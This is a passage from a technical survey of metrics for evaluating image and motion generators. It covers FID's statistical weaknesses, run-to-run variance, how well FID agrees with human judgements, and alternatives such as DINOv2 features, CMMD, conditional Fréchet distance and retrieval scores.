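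Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for any distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the original is not Gaussian, the matching Gaussian is one example. If it is Gaussian, a match can be built from random signs, like the −1 and +1 in the example. The proof covers every score that uses only means and covariances, so replacing Inception with another network doesn't remove the problem.

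The proof concerns embeddings and does not establish whether actual images could produce them. Chen tested this by adjusting the pixels of 512 small images of random noise until their Inception mean and covariance came close to those of a reference set from ImageNet. The resulting images still looked like noise. Their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs from outside the reference set scored 58.6. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the noise scored 31.1 and real images scored 76.0.

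Real photographs scored so badly because the sample was small. A set of 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions, while the embedding has 2,048 dimensions. Another 512 photographs vary in somewhat different directions, so the FID between the two sets is large even though both are real. The noise images had an unfair advantage because Chen fitted them to the reference set, including features it had only by chance.

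Chen also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 embeddings that help separate the effect of this fitting from the underlying weakness. The altered embeddings in the table form two clusters but keep the right mean and covariance.

| How the altered embeddings match the real ones | Embeddings per set | FID, altered | FID, other real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted exactly to the reference sample | 2,500 | 0.003 | 19.5 |
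| Drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance | 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance | 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

The altered embeddings get a better FID than real ones only when they are fitted to the reference sample. Otherwise, the two score almost the same, even with 25,000 embeddings. A larger sample therefore prevents noise from scoring better than real photographs by chance, but it does not make FID better at distinguishing the two distributions.

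Ordinary generators don't learn by matching Inception statistics, so there is no reason to suspect that models with good published scores produce noise. That risk is greater if developers train a model directly on a Fréchet distance.

### Chen's proposed alternative

Chen proposes a test called ZID, which looks at how similar images are to others in their own set. It pools the *m* real and *n* generated images and measures the similarity of every pair. For each measure of similarity, it then adds up the similarities among the real images, $S_r$, and among the generated images, $S_g$. From these sums it calculates their difference, $D = S_r - S_g$, and a weighted total:

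$$W = \frac{S_r}{m-1} + \frac{S_g}{n-1}$$

*W* is high when images resemble their own set more than the other set. *D* is negative when the generated images resemble one another more than the real images do, which suggests lost variety. Chen computes *W* and *D* with three measures of similarity and combines the six values into one score so that the others can't cancel a large value.

To find out whether the score could be chance, ZID shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recalculates it. With 499 shuffles, the p-value is

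$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high}}{500}$$

The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, higher than the score of any shuffle, while the held-out photographs scored 0.86, with a p-value of 0.328. The p-value formula gives 0.002 for the noise images, but Chen points out that this is not a valid p-value because the noise images were fitted to the same reference set.

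ZID can also show whether outputs have too little variety or too much. Chen tested the image generator DiT-XL/2 at guidance strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Stronger guidance makes outputs match the requested class more closely but reduces their variety. FID was lowest at 2 and higher at both weaker and stronger guidance. ZID showed that the outputs were too varied at 1 and not varied enough at 2, 4 and 8.

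In another test, Chen altered real embeddings in eight ways and compared sets of 200. ZID detected each kind of change in at least 70% of trials. Each of the 12 other metrics, including FID, had at least one kind of change that it missed in at least 92% of trials.

ZID still depends on the embedding, so it cannot detect anything the embedding doesn't capture. Its p-value is little help in choosing between models, because an imperfect generator will fail the test if the sample is large enough. The ZID score can rank models, but only at a fixed sample size. Chen checked those rankings against known distortions and generator settings, but that doesn't establish that the rankings match human preferences.

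### What Inception's features leave out

FID can only detect differences that change Inception's features, which the network learned in order to recognise ImageNet's classes. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects FID for pictures of faces. ImageNet has no class for "face" or "person", but it has classes for seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards.

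The team added one generated image at a time to a set of 49,999 and mapped which parts of the added image most influenced FID. For faces, the most influential parts were usually outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as a seat belt. For cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the influential parts were more often on the cat.

They then lowered FID without changing the generator or any of its images. They generated 250,000 images, gave each a weight, adjusted the weights to reduce FID, and drew 50,000 images at random according to those weights. As a check, they calculated the same distance with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions instead of ImageNet classes.

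| Type of image | FID, random selection | FID, weighted selection | Change in FID | Change with CLIP embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

(The dog experiment used only 25,000 candidate images.)

A 60% reduction in FID would normally be a major breakthrough, but the team saw no clear improvement in the images. Among the faces, obvious flaws were about as common in the 10% of images with the largest weights as in the 10% with the smallest. The team judged this by eye, and FID computed with CLIP features also fell a little, so the images may have improved slightly. Even so, most of the reduction in FID came from matching ImageNet classes more closely.

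The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN trained with the help of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its FID for faces was similar to that of StyleGAN2, an older GAN, but its faces were visibly more distorted. An earlier human study had also favoured StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet training steered the generator towards the features that FID measures.

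These experiments used GANs, and newer generators may not have the same flaws. But any generator could get a better FID by matching ImageNet classes, as long as researchers use Inception to calculate it. Motion FID uses a different network, so its weaknesses depend on what that network learned.

### How the number of images changes FID

FID is systematically too high when calculated from a limited number of images, because chance differences between the sets add to the distance. For the part of the formula that compares means, the average excess has a simple form. If the real mean is fixed and $\hat\mu_g$ is the mean of *N* generated images, then

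$$E\lVert \hat\mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{N}$$

The last term shrinks as *N* grows. It is also smaller for a model whose outputs vary less, so FID can favour a model that has lost variety when the sample is small. In one of Chen's tests with 2,500 images per set, moving every embedding 10% closer to the average lowered FID from 19.50 to 19.43. With 200 images per set, FID was worse for a severe loss of variety than for a mild one in only 27 of 100 trials.

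Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the whole score follows approximately

$$\text{FID}_N \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where *K* differs from model to model. Using the same number of images for every model is therefore not enough to guarantee a fair comparison. In the invented example below, model A is better than model B, but it also has a larger *K* (40,000 against 25,000).

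| Generated images | FID, model A | FID, model B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.0 | 10.2 | B |
| 50,000 | 5.8 | 5.7 | B |
| 100,000 | 5.4 | 5.45 | A |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 5.2 | A |

Chong and Forsyth found a real reversal of this kind between two GANs with the same design but separate training runs. They correct for this by calculating FID at several sample sizes, plotting the results against 1/*N*, and extending the line to 1/*N* = 0. In a test, they accurately predicted the FID for 100,000 images using only 50,000.

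Their conclusion that no comparison at a finite sample size is reliable is too strong for models whose scores clearly differ. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 11.65 for one face generator with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. If FID is plotted against the inverse of the sample size, extending the line through the last two results to an infinite sample gives about 4.55, so the score at 50,000 is about 0.75 too high. If another model's score were inflated by a fifth more than this, the two models could be ranked wrongly only if their true scores were within about 0.15 of each other.

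Small samples are a more serious problem. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID needed more than 2,000 samples to clearly separate synthetic images from ImageNet photographs.

FID also depends on the software used to compute it. The same face generator scored 5.30 with the original TensorFlow version of Inception and 3.69 with a PyTorch version. Copying a competing model's FID from another paper is therefore risky unless the sample size, software and image resizing all match.

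### Why the choice of prompts still matters

FID is computed without the prompts, but they affect the score because they influence which images the model generates. When researchers use captions from the real images as prompts, a model that can't draw giraffes will produce a set that lacks them, which may raise its FID. But if users ask for watercolours and the reference set contains only photographs, a model that follows the prompts may score worse than one that always returns photographs. FID is therefore more informative when the prompts and the reference images cover the same content and styles.

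### How much FID changes after retraining

Training a generator involves chance, so repeating the same recipe produces a different model. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much this affects FID by training several hundred SiT networks, a family of image generators, on ImageNet. In the main experiment, they trained the same network 25 times with different random seeds and calculated each trained model's FID ten times, generating new images each time.

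The 250 FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, although every network was trained with the same recipe. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.438 (about 1.3% of the average score), 3.2 times the standard deviation of 0.137 (0.4%) between sets of images generated by the same network. Error bars based only on generating new images therefore leave out most of the uncertainty about a recipe's FID.

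The team then varied one source of chance at a time. The noise added during training affected FID the most, with a standard deviation of 0.336, followed by the network's starting values (0.294) and the order of the training images (0.221). With all three fixed, tiny differences in how the computers rounded numbers still produced different networks, but the standard deviation in FID was only 0.047.

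FID still varied between runs with longer training and larger networks. Across four network sizes and many stages of training, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.74% to 2.06% of the average FID. For the largest network, the luckiest run reached the unluckiest run's final FID in half as many training steps.

Tuning the guidance separately for each run and set of samples reduced the spread from 1.26% to 0.67%. It also changed the order of the runs, and 8 of the 25 moved by at least five places.

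Dufour and colleagues give several thresholds for a meaningful difference. They treat gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive in their summary, give 2% in their advice to practitioners, and elsewhere warn against reporting gains below 3–4% without repeated training. The 3–4% threshold is safer for comparing two single runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.9%. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 1.3% about half the time, and by more than 3.7% one time in twenty. Training each recipe five times and averaging the scores would reduce the 3.7% figure to about 1.6%.

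These thresholds apply to claims that one training method is better than another. Someone choosing between two finished models doesn't need to know how a retrained version would score. For that choice, only the 0.4% variation from resampling matters, and a gap of more than about 1.1% is unlikely to be chance, though it could still reflect one of FID's other weaknesses.

The percentages come from one family of models on one dataset, so they may not hold elsewhere. In the 2024 motion study, FID rose 23% after preference tuning, which is far above these thresholds, but the amount of chance variation in motion FID could be very different.

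### What FID does well

FID takes little enough compute to calculate throughout training. Heusel and colleagues calculated it after every 1,000 updates of one GAN, which would be impractical with human labellers. The same images and software also give essentially the same score every time, whereas a second group of labellers may vote differently.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID reliable for spotting failed training runs and checking whether a model is still improving. They also find that lower scores usually mean better images when researchers adjust the settings of a single model. This assessment draws on conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generative models. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues are more cautious about using FID to compare models with different designs or training methods, because one model may match ImageNet's classes better without producing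 better images.

FID can also detect missing variety that side-by-side votes would overlook. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes five models trained on CIFAR-10, each without two of its ten classes, with each class missing from exactly one model. Their average FID was 9.65, compared with 4.79 for models trained on all ten classes. Picking one of the five models at random for each image lowered FID to 5.86. The images still came from the same models, so the improvement came from combining their different ranges of classes.

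Chen found similar results with an older face generator and a setting called truncation, which makes faces more typical but less varied. With 5,000 images per set, FID worsened from 5.97 without truncation to 57.89 with the strongest truncation, even though the share of generated faces that fell within the range of the reference faces rose from 82% to 96%.

FID is especially sensitive to missing categories. In Chen's tests with 200 images per set, it detected the loss of two of CIFAR-10's ten classes in 93% of trials, more often than ZID or any other metric in that comparison. But when all ten classes remained and every embedding moved 5% closer to the average, FID detected the change in only 8% of trials, compared with 97% for ZID.

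## How well FID and its successors match human judgement

Researchers test how well FID matches human judgement by scoring a group of models with each and comparing the rankings. Published correlations range from almost zero to strong, partly because the studies used different models and images.

### Real-or-fake judgements of GANs

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test of realism that cost about $60 per model. Thirty participants each looked at 50 real and 50 generated images, one at a time and with no time limit, and judged whether each was real or fake. The HYPE score is the share of wrong answers across both real and generated images, and a score of 50% means people cannot tell the two apart.

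The first experiment used GANs trained on two datasets of faces, CelebA and FFHQ. Two of the entries used truncation, which reduces variety.

| Model | Dataset | HYPE score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | CelebA | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN | FFHQ | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BEGAN | CelebA | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA | 3.8% | 43.6 |

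The Spearman correlation between FID and the human scores was −0.029, where −1 would mean perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues concluded that FID is not highly correlated with human judgement. But this result depends almost entirely on the first row, and without it the correlation is −0.8. Truncation reduces variety, which FID rightly penalises, but on FFHQ it raised FID only from 4.4 to 13.8, so the first row's FID of 131.7 may have another cause.

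Pooling the datasets also hid some agreement, because FID scores from different datasets are not comparable. In a second experiment, participants judged three GAN settings on five ImageNet classes. The pooled correlation was only −0.282, but within each class, FID put 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order as people. For four models trained on CIFAR-10, HYPE reports a correlation of +0.6, but the scores in its table give −0.8, which it reports for a different metric. HYPE is therefore much weaker evidence against FID than the correlation of −0.029 makes it appear.

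### The 2023 study of 41 models

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test of the same kind in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They compared 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or a dataset of bedroom photographs. The models included GANs and diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. After a training period to learn what the real images looked like, they judged single images as real or fake.

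Stein and colleagues found that diffusion models fooled people most often on three of four datasets, and about as often as GANs on the fourth, a dataset of faces. Yet GANs often had the better FID, even on ImageNet, the dataset Inception was trained on. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception's features correlated strongly with people's error rate.

A correlation counted as strong if it was at least 0.5 in absolute value and statistically significant. Each of the other three datasets had only 8 to 11 models, so a correlation had to reach about 0.6 to 0.7 to be significant. FID may still have correlated moderately with human judgement. The pattern across types of model is more convincing because it recurred on several datasets.

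The participants judged realism, which is different from preference. Someone might correctly identify a polished illustration as generated and still choose it over a dull photograph. These results don't show how well FID would match side-by-side votes on which image people like better.

### Whether diversity explains the gap

Diffusion models might have looked more realistic and still deserved a worse FID because their images varied less. Stein and colleagues tested this explanation with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. For *n* images, it starts from a table *K* of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for identical images. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, then

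$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

A hundred copies of one image score 1. Ten copies each of ten images that have nothing in common score 10.

The team calculated the score separately for each ImageNet class, because a score for the whole set mostly reflects differences between classes. With strong guidance, the diffusion model DiT produced images that were visibly more alike within each class. The per-class score fell, but the overall score rose.

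A loss of variety did not explain the gap. GigaGAN, for example, had a better FID than most diffusion models, although its per-class variety was further from that of real images. The team also checked whether participants mistook unusual images for fakes, which would have put more varied models at a disadvantage. The judgements of real images, about 13 per image on average, showed no sign of this bias.

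The variety test covered only ImageNet. It also measured similarity with DINOv2, the network the paper recommends to replace Inception, so the two findings are not fully independent.

Variety explains some individual disagreements between people and metrics. In HYPE, truncation made StyleGAN's FFHQ faces more convincing to people but worsened their FID. Strong guidance made DiT's images look more realistic to people but worsened their Fréchet distance, even with DINOv2 features. In both cases, people could be judging realism accurately while the metric accurately reflects a loss of variety.

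### Where FID and people agree

FID tends to match human judgement better when the images differ widely in quality. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, trained one GAN on faces and saved 24 versions as its FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. Twenty participants saw 30 faces from each version, mixed with 720 photographs. Each image appeared for 350 milliseconds before participants judged it real or fake. In general, the lower a version's FID, the more of its faces people judged real. They judged faces from the best versions real more often than the photographs.

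This supports the view of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that FID is useful for tracking a single model. But Nierula and colleagues kept a version only if its FID was better than the previous version's, so participants would never have seen a version with better faces but a worse FID.

The paper also reports that some versions with a low FID produced faces that participants rejected, often because of badly drawn glasses or unnatural skin. Nierula and colleagues call these blind spots in FID, but FID scores a whole version, and even a good version will produce some bad faces. Inception's features may well give too little weight to glasses, but the evidence for this comes from selected examples.

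*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) tested a variant of FID on 116 groups of photographs, each with a different kind of distortion, such as blur, noise or typical GAN errors. People had made about 1.13 million judgements of these images. The metric's ranking of the groups had a Spearman correlation of 0.656 with the ranking from human judgements.

A wider range of model quality raises a metric's correlation with human judgement even if the metric's errors stay the same size. In this invented example, people rank eight models from A (best) to H (worst).

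| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| FID | 14 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 |

Across all eight models, FID orders 22 of the 28 pairs (79%) as people do, and its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with theirs. Among the best four, it orders only three of the six pairs as people do, and the correlation is zero. FID separates the good models from the bad ones but cannot rank the good ones. A researcher choosing between the latest models would be comparing models like the best four.

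The results in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) seem to follow this pattern. FID ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly on HPDv2, a set of human rankings that covers nine mostly older models and real photographs. It also correctly ordered all four models from PartiPrompts Arena, a voting site that has since closed. But for nine modern models with prompts from COCO, it ordered only 41.7% of pairs correctly.

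The paper calls its correlations strong or weak but reports their squares, which hide the direction. For FID, it reports 0.70 on HPDv2 and 0.08 on COCO. The scores in its tables give correlations of about −0.84 and +0.29, so on COCO, models that people preferred tended to have a slightly worse FID.

A narrower range of quality is unlikely to be the main reason for this drop. The nine modern models spanned 419 rating points, so people would choose the best over the worst about 92% of the time. Two other changes may matter more:

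- **Reference images.** For HPDv2 and PartiPrompts, Koo and colleagues used the image that people liked most for each prompt as the reference. A model that won often therefore supplied many of the images against which it was scored, which would lower its FID. For COCO, the references were ordinary photographs.
- **The votes.** On HPDv2 and PartiPrompts, people had judged the same images that the metrics scored. The ratings for the modern models came from Artificial Analysis, where people had voted on different images from different prompts.

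The first difference makes FID look too good on the older models, and the second may make it look too poor on the newer ones. COCO may also be an unsuitable reference set. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a case where using more computation per image made the results visibly sharper but worsened FID on COCO. It finds that FID is more likely to worsen this way when the reference images are very varied.

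### Training a generator to lower its FID

If FID measured visual quality well, training a generator to lower it should produce better images until they looked real. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, tried this. Earlier attempts had struggled because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Their method keeps a running estimate instead:

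1. The generator produces a batch of 1,024 images, and a network such as Inception computes their embeddings.
2. The program blends the batch's mean $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ into a running mean, $\mu \leftarrow 0.999\,\mu + 0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$. It updates the covariance in a similar way.
3. It calculates the Fréchet distance from these running values and adjusts the generator to reduce it, using only the current batch to work out the adjustment.

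The method was applied to generators that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet. For one small generator, training on each batch alone, without the running estimate, worsened FID from 3.31 to 3.84, while the full method lowered it to 0.81. The largest models reached 0.72.

FID on ImageNet measures the distance to the training images, and the 50,000 real images set aside for validation have an FID of 1.68. Several generators have had lower, and therefore better, scores than these real images, although people could still easily tell the generated images from photographs.

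Yang and colleagues therefore added a score based on six networks. For each network, they divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the validation images, then average the six ratios:

$$\text{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\text{FD}_i(\text{generated}, \text{training})}{\text{FD}_i(\text{validation}, \text{training})}$$

Real validation images score exactly 1, and higher scores are worse. The table shows the team's results from tuning the small generator with different networks.

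| Network used for tuning | FID | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images, for comparison | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Tuning with DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 worsened FID, but Yang and colleagues found that the resulting models generated objects with better structure than the model with the lowest FID.

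They also deliberately pushed the method too far, multiplying the learning rate by 100 and training the same small generator on the Inception Score as well as FID. Its Inception Score rose to 660, compared with 232 for real images, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-network ratio rose to 50.66. This is over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving a score while the quality it is meant to measure falls. A later paper, *AdvFD* (2026), calls the problem "Fréchet hacking".

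For the human test, labellers saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or declared a tie. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. They preferred the tuned generator to the original in all three model families tested. Labellers also compared images from three generators with real validation images. They preferred the real images to all three, by the smallest margin for a large model tuned with three networks.

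The votes comparing generated images with real ones clearly contradict FID, which was 0.77 for that generator and 1.68 for the photographs. The other votes agree with FID, which tuning had lowered from 2.29 to 0.77 for the same model. Labellers never compared a version tuned only with Inception to one tuned with SigLIP2 or DINOv2. The claim that the lowest FID did not produce the best images therefore depends on the team's own inspection and the six-network ratio. Labellers did not vote on the over-optimised images either, although the faults in those images were easy to see.

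### What votes on single images miss

People judging single images can also give a useless model a high score. A program that returned random training images would fool them as often as any generator could and would have an excellent FID, so no one could tell from either score that it had created nothing new.

Stein and colleagues searched 100,000 images from each of their 41 models for copies of training images. On CIFAR-10, most models reproduced some training images almost exactly. The team found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on the three larger datasets, but some images generated by the ImageNet and bedroom models closely reconstructed a training image. For one large diffusion model, these made up less than 0.5% of the output. The search was not designed to find images that combine pieces of several training images.

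Automatic tests for whether a model had copied its training images were unreliable. Two of them gave almost the same results when Stein and colleagues replaced the training images with test images, which the models were not trained on and could not have copied. The researchers recommend searching for copies by comparing pixels, although this takes more work.

Showing several images from each model helps labellers notice repetition. Suppose a model can produce only 20 different pictures for a prompt, all equally likely. A labeller who sees one picture cannot detect this. With four pictures, the chance of at least one repeat is 27%, and with nine it is 88%.

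Missing content is harder to notice. If a model never draws two of ten equally common dog breeds, a grid of nine of its dogs will lack both. But a model that draws all ten would also produce such a grid 13% of the time, and few labellers would check for missing breeds.

Grids also give more weight to rare faults. If 5% of one model's images are faulty and 10% of another's are, a grid of nine contains at least one faulty image 37% of the time for the first model and 61% for the second. Stein and colleagues criticise an earlier study that asked people to judge the realism of sets, because one image can determine how people judge the whole set. This is a serious problem if researchers want to know how realistic a typical image looks, but less so if they want to know how often users will see a bad one.

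Showing raters a grid of generated images tests variety only if researchers ask about it. Yang and colleagues showed grids of nine images but asked only about fidelity. Raters who don't know the training images can't recognize copies of them, even in a large grid.

### Replacing Inception with DINOv2

Stein and colleagues traced most of FID's disagreement with people to the Inception network. Three different formulas for the distance between real and generated images gave nearly the same rankings when they used the same network. Changing the network affected the rankings much more.

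"Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models" recommends DINOv2, which learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. Maps of the most influential parts of each image showed that Inception often responded to a single object, while DINOv2 usually responded to the main objects and the overall layout. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance agreed with people much better and no longer ranked GANs above diffusion models that produced more realistic images.

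The team chose DINOv2 after comparing several networks on the same human judgements, so the choice may be partly tailored to those data. *GICDM* (2026) later used the same data to test metrics that measure only fidelity. Some correlated with human judgement when they used DINOv2 features, but those based on Inception showed almost no significant correlation. On faces, none of the metrics correlated significantly with human judgement.

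Koo and colleagues' results are less favourable to DINOv2. The table shows the share of model pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as people did.

| Metric | HPDv2 (10 sets of images) | PartiPrompts (4 models) | COCO prompts (9 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 86.7% | 100% | 41.7% |
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | 86.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
| CMMD | 80.0% | 100% | 30.6% |
| Conditional Fréchet distance | 91.1% | 100% | 66.7% |

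DINOv2 did no better than Inception here, but the problems with the reference images and votes affect every row. Stein and colleagues' design was cleaner because people judged images from the same sets that the metrics scored.

DINOv2 can also be over-optimised. When Yang and colleagues tuned the small generator with DINOv2, its DINOv2 ratio fell from 10.13 to 2.11, but its ratio for MAE, another network that learned without labels, fell only from 13.81 to 10.88. Anyone judging by DINOv2 alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

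### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed CMMD, which replaces both the network and the formula. It uses embeddings from CLIP and a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares individual images instead of means and covariances. For real images $x, x'$ and generated images $y, y'$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The similarity $k$ is close to 1 for two images with nearly the same embedding and falls towards 0 as their embeddings move apart. The distance rises if the generated images resemble each other more than they resemble the real ones.

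MMD can detect differences that FID cannot. In the previous section, a model that produced only −1 and +1 had an FID of zero because its outputs had the same mean and spread as a bell curve. With the kernel $k = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, its squared MMD is about 0.04, and only identical distributions score zero. This fixes a flaw in FID's formula but doesn't guarantee that the score matches what people notice.

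Little human evidence supports CMMD. Nierula and colleagues list the CMMD paper among studies that used one to three raters or did not report the number. Koo and colleagues found that CMMD ordered fewer pairs correctly than FID on both HPDv2 and COCO.

### Conditional Fréchet distance

FID, CMMD and the DINOv2 version all ignore the prompt. Koo and colleagues propose a metric, cFreD, that compares the distribution of real and generated images for each prompt, then averages over the prompts:

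$$\text{cFreD} = E_x\left[\lVert \mu_{y|x} - \mu_{\hat{y}|x} \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{y|x} + \Sigma_{\hat{y}|x} - 2\left(\Sigma_{y|x}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\hat{y}|x}\,\Sigma_{y|x}^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the prompt, $y$ is the embedding of a real image and $\hat{y}$ is the embedding of a generated one. A dataset often has only one image per prompt, which is too few to measure a mean and covariance directly, so the metric estimates them from how image and text embeddings vary together across the whole dataset.

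Koo and colleagues give the example of a model that draws a cat when asked for a dog and a dog when asked for a cat. Suppose each embedding is a single number, −1 for dogs and +1 for cats. The real and generated images both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so FID is 0. But for each prompt, the real and generated images are 2 apart, so cFreD is 2² = 4.

On HPDv2, cFreD put 41 of 45 pairs of models in the same order as human raters did, compared with 39 for FID. On COCO, cFreD matched the human order on 24 of 36 pairs and FID matched it on 15. A random ranking of the nine COCO models would match at least 24 pairs about one time in eight, so cFreD's larger lead there could be due to chance.

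The choice of networks may also have helped. Koo and colleagues selected them after testing combinations of 43 image networks and 43 text networks against human preferences on PartiPrompts, so the PartiPrompts result is not an independent test. The supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* shows that on COCO, the correlation with human preferences ranged from about 0 to 0.3 depending on the combination.

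Weights tuned on one dataset can transfer poorly to another. The team combined FID with CLIP score and tuned the weights on COCO, where the mixture ordered 60% of pairs correctly. The same mixture ordered only 30% correctly on HPDv2.

### The six-network ratio

Yang and colleagues' ratio makes it harder for a generator to score well by optimising for one network. Unlike FID, it correctly ranked the over-optimised generator below the original. It also ranked real images (1.00) ahead of the best generator (1.89), in line with the human votes.

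But labellers judged only a few of the models ranked with the ratio. Yang and colleagues do not report how well the ratio correlates with human preferences across many generators, and they say it should not replace human evaluation. Like FID, the ratio compares only means and covariances.

The six networks don't have equal influence either. For the original small generator, CLIP and SigLIP2 account for two thirds of the total, and Inception for only 2%. A model could therefore get a much better score by improving only on CLIP and SigLIP2.

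The comparison also favours the team's own models, because the team tuned its best generator with three of the six networks. That generator scored 1.89, 38% lower than the 3.04 of REPA-E, the best earlier model. On the three networks not used for tuning, it averaged 2.69 and REPA-E averaged 3.33, so its lead shrinks to 19%.

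## Retrieval and text-similarity scores

FID and most of its successors do not use the prompt, so researchers measure prompt alignment separately. The usual method uses two networks, one for texts and one for outputs, trained to place matching pairs close together in a shared embedding space.

### How R-precision works

Motion researchers usually take both networks from HumanML3D's creators. R-precision then ranks each motion's own caption against 31 captions from other motions by distance from the motion.

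If $r_i$ is that rank for motion *i*, the score for *N* motions is

$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Random guessing would give a top-1 score of 3% and a top-3 score of 9%.

In the invented example below, the prompt is "a person walks forward and then sits down", but the model produces a figure that walks forward and never sits. The table shows the distances from this motion to its own caption and to three wrong captions, from two lists.

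| Unrelated captions | Distance | Similar captions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own caption** | 2.1 | "a person walks forward" | 1.2 |
| "a person throws a ball" | 4.6 | "a person walks forward and stops" | 1.5 |
| "a person kicks twice" | 4.9 | "a person walks ahead slowly" | 1.8 |
| "a person does a cartwheel" | 5.3 | **Own caption** | 2.1 |

Even though the motion is missing half of the action, its correct caption ranks first when the incorrect captions are unrelated to it, but falls outside the top three when they are similar. Researchers choose the incorrect captions at random, so most of them are easy to tell apart from the correct one.

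The random draw can also lower the score of a correct motion. Voas and colleagues point out that many HumanML3D descriptions are nearly the same, so the motion can lie closest to another caption that fits it equally well. This is one reason real recordings reach a top-1 score of only 51.1%.

Retrieval scores from caption lists of different lengths are not comparable. Real recordings that score 51.1% on a list of 32 would score only about $0.511^{99/31} \approx 12\%$ on a list of 100 if each wrong caption had the same independent chance of ranking above the right one.

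### Multimodal distance and CLIP score

Multimodal distance leaves out the wrong captions and averages the distance between each motion and its own caption:

$$\text{MM distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_{\text{text}}(t_i) - f_{\text{motion}}(m_i) \rVert$$

Here $f_{\text{text}}$ and $f_{\text{motion}}$ are the two networks, and lower scores are better. The motion in the example contributes 2.1 whichever list of captions is used, so easy captions can't improve its score. The score is hard to interpret without a reference point, such as the average of 2.974 for real HumanML3D recordings.

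CLIP score does the same for images, using the angle between the embeddings instead of the distance. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*, it is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A higher score is better. If embeddings had only two numbers, an image at (3, 4) and a text at (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while the same image and a text at (4, −3) would score 0.

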